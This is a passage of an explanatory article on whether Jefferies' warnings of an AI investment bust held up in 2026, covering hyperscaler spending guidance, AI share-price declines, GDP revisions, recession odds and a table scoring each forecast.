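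A smaller bust would require much less stimulus. If each dollar of stimulus added a dollar to output, offsetting Furman's half-point loss would cost about $170 billion. Offsetting the two-point loss in Bloomberg's scenario would cost about $670 billion and raise the deficit to more than 8% of GDP. The cost would be higher in practice, since people would save some of the money and spend some on imports, and tax revenue would also be falling.

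The United States could probably borrow $170 billion without much trouble. If it borrowed $670 billion, investors might demand higher interest rates, which would undo some of the benefit. Pearce expects the next recession to be "deeper and more painful" because deficits and interest payments have used up money that could have supported the economy. The chief economists surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) regard government support as the main source of resilience since 2020 but expect it to play a smaller role from now on.

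Politics could matter more than the bond market. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so President Trump would need their agreement to pass a stimulus. Krugman predicts that the two sides would fail to agree and that a bust within two years would bring no response. Furman is less sure because, according to Raw Story, he pointed out that Trump had acted aggressively during the pandemic and might like to sign stimulus cheques.

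### What economists think the odds are

In late November, the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business and the *Financial Times* asked macroeconomists when the next recession would begin. The most common answer was 2029 or later, and the economists thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending, according to Chinn's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) on Econbrowser. Chinn notes that such a collapse is hard to separate from a stock market crash, since technology companies make up a third to a half of the S&P 500's value. He can also easily imagine larger shocks to the industry's financing than the forecasts allow for.

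Booth also asked a panel of finance experts whether investment in AI endangers the wider economy, and whether the way that money circulates within the industry adds to the risk. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, Darrell Duffie of Stanford argues that suppliers who fund their own customers make the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT thinks they make it safer for everyone else, because more of the losses would stay inside the industry and fewer would reach banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke, who was undecided, notes that Nvidia's lending is small relative to its cash flow, unlike the lending of telecoms suppliers such as Lucent in 1999.

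Parker's argument is persuasive for chip makers' own investments, but less so for the bonds and private loans that outsiders have bought. Pringle reports that Goldman Sachs put AI-related borrowing at $500 billion in 2026 alone.

In the *Wall Street Journal*'s October survey, the median forecaster put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 24%. Caldwell considers that low by historical standards, and thinks forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the figure. A New York Fed model, which uses only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on government debt, gave a 12.4% chance.

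But these are the odds of a recession from any cause, and they do not show how dangerous an AI collapse would be if it happened. Suppose forecasters see a 20% chance of a collapse within the year, and a 15% chance of a recession without one. Both figures are invented. To arrive at 24% overall, they must believe that a collapse would bring a recession 60% of the time:

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.24

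A forecaster could agree with Jefferies that the economy is vulnerable to a collapse in AI investment and still put the chance of a recession at 24%.

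## What happened in 2026

AI capital spending did not collapse in 2026. By autumn, the four hyperscalers were on course to spend about $730 billion for the year, roughly 80% more than the $400 billion that Goldman Sachs counted for 2025. Investors turned against many AI shares, as Jefferies had expected, but the US economy kept growing.

### What the hyperscalers spent

Companies give investors a forecast of their own spending, called guidance. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the guidance for 2026 changed during the year.

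| | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | Over $640 billion |
| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their nine-month total to over $515 billion, above the $480 billion that Jefferies had cited for the whole year.

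The two figures may not measure the same thing, because ANI described the $480 billion as spending on AI, while the guidance covers everything the companies build or buy. Amazon, for example, spent $79 billion in the third quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to other things, such as its delivery network. If AI accounted for about two-thirds of the four companies' spending in 2026, the January figure was almost exactly right.

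But Jefferies probably meant total spending. ANI's *Tech giants ramp up AI spending, but returns remain uncertain* reports that by May the bank put "AI-related" capital spending at about $700 billion for 2026, close to the companies' guidance for all their spending. If so, actual spending will be about 50% higher than the January forecast. ComSoc Techblog (2025) had already put hyperscalers' 2026 spending higher, at about $600 billion, though perhaps for more than four companies.

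Only Microsoft cut its spending guidance in October, and it did so because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity, not because it wanted less. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Alphabet has also signed $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending for 2026. Some of that is for energy and other running costs, but commitments this large would make it expensive to stop suddenly.

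Spending may still level off for a while. The companies' guidance implies fourth-quarter spending of $205 billion to $225 billion, between 2% less and 7% more than in the third quarter, when spending rose 22%. AI investment could therefore add much less to growth at the end of 2026 even if every company keeps to its plan. The estimate is rough because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while its quarterly figure also includes some leased equipment.

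### When investors began to doubt the returns

Jefferies expected investors to begin questioning the returns on AI spending by the middle of 2026. They did, but this was easy to forecast because, by Jefferies' own account, some investors were already asking in late 2025. In February, Microsoft's shares were 27% below their peak of the previous year, Amazon's 21% and Meta's 16% (Business Today, 2026). Jefferies wrote that month that the questioning "has only just started", according to *AI Capex Returns Questioned as Big Tech Leadership Weakens*.

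The evidence was mixed at mid-year. On 21 June, Jefferies said shareholders were still focused on strong profit growth (ANI, *AI Spending Boom May Keep US Inflation, Interest Rates Elevated*, 2026). Two weeks later, it reported that the four hyperscalers' shares had fallen 8.7% since late May and had lagged the S&P 500 by 10.2% since early May (ANI, *AI capex cycle likely to end with market pushback, not spending cuts*).

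Chip shares held up for longer. The PHLX semiconductor index, which follows large chip companies, peaked in June and had fallen 34% by 19 November, MarketWatch reports. Investors may have doubted at first that Amazon would earn back its spending, which is a reason to sell Amazon but not the suppliers it pays. They may have sold the suppliers later because they began to expect fewer orders. Barclays noted that by November leading chip companies were trading at only three to four times their expected yearly profits, a price at which few investors would sell unless they thought those profits would soon fall.

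Investors reacted most clearly to a hyperscaler's spending on 29 October, when Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, their worst day on record, after the company reported negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion for the third quarter. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, contrasts Alphabet with Microsoft, which had strong cloud growth and still generated more cash than it spent. Some investors were evidently judging the companies individually instead of abandoning them all.

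Jefferies had also expected the worry to spread to data-centre financiers and energy companies. Lenders did become wary of neoclouds such as CoreWeave. But suppliers of power equipment were still doing well. Cailianshe reports surging data-centre business at Caterpillar, GE Vernova and Eaton. On 1 December, shares in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, rose more than 18% on reports that SpaceX would use them to power a data centre.

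### Shares in early December

Shares rebounded on 27 November, but the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The recovery continued into the next week, but on Friday 4 December technology shares in the S&P 500 fell by more than 3.8%. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that the market lost all of that week's gains.

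Worries about OpenAI's revenue were one cause of the sell-off in AI stocks. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

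Shares in AI companies had fallen sharply, but the rest of the market had fallen very little. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq at 24,187, both less than 4% below their levels of 13 November. In late November, American shares were still about 20% higher than at the start of 2025.

### Other reasons for the fall

There was bad news besides the doubts about AI. Interest rates were high, the US-Israeli war against Iran had pushed up the price of oil, voters had elected candidates who wanted to restrict data centres, and Nvidia was in turmoil.

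Interest rates were probably not the main cause of the fall in AI companies' shares, although higher rates tend to hurt those shares more than most. The yield on ten-year government bonds was about 5.14% in mid-November, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December. If rates were the main cause, AI shares should have recovered when yields fell, but on 4 December both fell together. The same happened between early October and early November, when Caldwell found technology shares down about 9% while other American shares did well.

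Jefferies argued in June that AI spending was keeping inflation and interest rates up. If so, some of the apparent damage from interest rates is a side effect of the AI boom.

Oil prices explain the moves in AI shares even less. On 1 December, oil rose nearly 5% after new attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and AI shares rose too (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). On 4 December, both fell. A few days prove little, but oil and chip shares were also falling together in mid-November.

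In the November elections, several Democrats won after campaigning to limit data centres. Chip shares had been falling since June, and Alphabet's record fall came before the vote, so the elections can't have started the decline, though they may have added to it. In Ma's article, Oxford Economics considers a national pause on new data centres unlikely and expects state and local governments to have more influence. A legal limit would reduce AI investment even if the investment was profitable, so it could cause the fall that Jefferies feared, though for a reason Jefferies did not give.

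The causes of Nvidia's troubles are the hardest to separate. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned on 12 November. The next day HSBC cut its share price target from $360 to $170, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026). The White House intervened in the board's decision, a step Cailianshe calls unprecedented, and by 1 December Huang was testifying to Congress as chief executive. Senators questioned him about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips. On 4 December the shares fell another 7.8% after a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

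These events affect how companies pay for data centres, though they don't show that the centres are unprofitable. Nvidia had lent money to its customers and guaranteed some of their debts. Thomas Hayes, an investment manager quoted by Xinhua, thought this support was now over and called the resignation a "short-term death blow" to the industry. The 34% fall in chip shares includes a week of this turmoil, so only part of it reflects doubts about AI's returns. Alphabet's 12% fall is better evidence of those doubts, because it followed directly from the company's own accounts.

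### How the economy did

The official growth figures for 2026 are all positive, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis has revised each of them upwards.

| Annualised growth in real GDP | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The earlier figures for the first two quarters come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). The only figure for the fourth quarter is GDPNow, a running estimate the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta makes from monthly data. It was 2.9% on 25 November, according to Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026).

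These revisions explain most of the conflicting numbers in the press. Barclays wrote that the economy had grown 2.7% in the first three quarters, which is the average of 2.5%, 2.2% and the old third-quarter figure of 3.4%. With the new figure of 4.3%, the average is 3.0%. Caldwell's 2.3% compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so all three comparisons include the last quarter of 2025, when the economy hardly grew. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.3%, so an article that quotes that figure without a year could be referring to either year.

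Households and companies both spent more. Private demand, which is consumption plus private fixed investment, grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). GDP grew more slowly because exports fell and imports rose, and some of the imports were equipment for data centres. The bureau's first estimate put private demand growth at 4.9% and consumption growth at 3.8%. Consumption is almost four-fifths of private demand, so on those figures fixed investment must have grown at an annual rate of about 9%.

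October was weaker. Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled, although incomes rose 0.7%, and that households saved 4.1% of their income, up from 3.6% in September. The worst falls in share prices came later, so they probably don't explain the stall. Inflation is a possible reason. Prices had risen 3.8% in a year, while Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026) shows that hourly pay rose only 3.0% in the year to November.

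The labour market was weak but not in recession. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, the lowest since January 2025, but mainly because people left the workforce. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, after adding an average of 71,000 a month during 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 was probably enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was adding almost no new job seekers.

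### Why shares could fall while output grew

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years, while GDP measures current production. When Nvidia's shares lose 7.8% in a day, construction of data centres continues the next day. The hyperscalers had set their 2026 budgets before the worst of the sell-off and were still spending the money.

The growth figures also mostly cover an earlier period. The third quarter ended on 30 September, a month before Alphabet's record fall. Households adjust their spending slowly, so even a strong response to the November losses would barely show in the data before 2027. Because most shares outside technology held up, shareholders as a group lost much less than owners of chip companies did.

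In 2026, several months of doubt about AI's returns did not stop the hyperscalers from spending or push the economy into recession. Jefferies had warned about what would happen if AI investment suddenly collapsed. That investment instead grew by more than 80% in a year, so the economy's growth during that time doesn't show how it would cope with a collapse.

The strong third quarter is also consistent with Jefferies' warning. Brown attributes part of the upward revision to AI and software investment, and Barclays estimates that AI added more than one percentage point to growth during the year.

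### How Jefferies' forecasts changed

In the spring, Jefferies suggested that 2026 could be the peak year for AI capital spending, according to Investing.com's *US AI spending peak may arrive this year, Jefferies warns*. Jefferies cited investors' growing scrutiny and the companies' increasing use of debt. For 2026 to be the peak, spending would have to fall in 2027, but the 2027 forecasts that Jefferies quoted rose from about $800 billion in May to $870 billion in July and $993 billion in October. Christopher Wood cited the October figure but asked whether the companies would spend that much.

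By the summer Jefferies had shifted its emphasis from spending to share prices. ANI's *Jefferies warns AI malinvestment, not chip supply, will end current tech cycle* reports that on 27 June Jefferies saw "zero sign of AI capex slowing" and thought the main danger was that investors would suddenly realise the money was lost. On 5 July Jefferies wrote that pushback from investors, rather than spending cuts by the hyperscalers, would probably end the cycle. It expected the turning point to come when investors noticed how much of the hyperscalers' money was going to Asian chip makers. The combined value of the South Korean and Taiwanese stock markets had tripled since the start of 2023, to $9.8 trillion.

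If "the end" means falling share prices, it had arguably begun by November. If it means less investment, it still depended on shareholders pressing managers to cut spending, and Hoffman (2026), in *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them*, thought nothing else would make them do so. In January the companies had enough cash to ignore their shareholders, but by October that had changed. The four companies' free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling new shares, so it would have to persuade shareholders to provide the money.

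In late July Jefferies described "massive capital destruction in the US" as the most likely long-term outcome, with customers moving to cheaper Chinese models. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) supports this with figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In one week in July, the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 36 trillion tokens and the leading US models 7 trillion. By late September the figures were 76 trillion and 14 trillion, 龙 reports. The trend is real, but the token counts exaggerate the commercial threat, because Chinese models cost less per token and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

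In the October letter, Wood predicted a major reset "at some point" in the near future and expected credit markets to determine its timing. Neither this nor the July forecast quite repeats the January warning about harm to the US economy, because capital destruction is a loss to investors and need not reduce output much. If Amazon wrote off half the value of a data centre but kept it running, its shareholders would be poorer and GDP would be the same. The press accounts of the later notes contain no estimate of how much a bust would hurt the US economy.

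| Forecast | Date attached | What would settle it | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers spend $480 billion on AI (January) | 2026 | Full-year accounts, if they separate AI from the rest | Total guidance of $720–740 billion |
| Investors begin to question returns (January) | Mid-2026 | Share prices and investors' statements | Broadly right, though the doubts began earlier |
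| AI capital spending peaks (spring) | 2026 | Spending in 2027 | Companies plan to spend more |
| Markets push back before companies cut (July) | None | The order in which the two happen | Shares down, spending still rising |
| "Massive capital destruction" (July) | None | Large, lasting losses on data centres | No such losses yet at the hyperscalers |
| A reset led by credit markets (October) | "Not too distant future" | Lenders refusing hyperscalers | Lenders wary of neoclouds, still lending to the strongest companies |
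| A sudden collapse in spending hurts the economy (January) | None | A collapse | It has not happened |

The forecasts without dates can't be proven wrong yet, and some may never be. If AI companies lose money in 2031, Wood could still say he predicted it. The claim that spending would peak in 2026 is much riskier, because almost every other forecast contradicts it. It can be fully checked in early 2028, when the companies have reported their spending for all of 2027. Investors will have a good idea much sooner, since the hyperscalers usually give guidance for the year with the results they publish in January and February.
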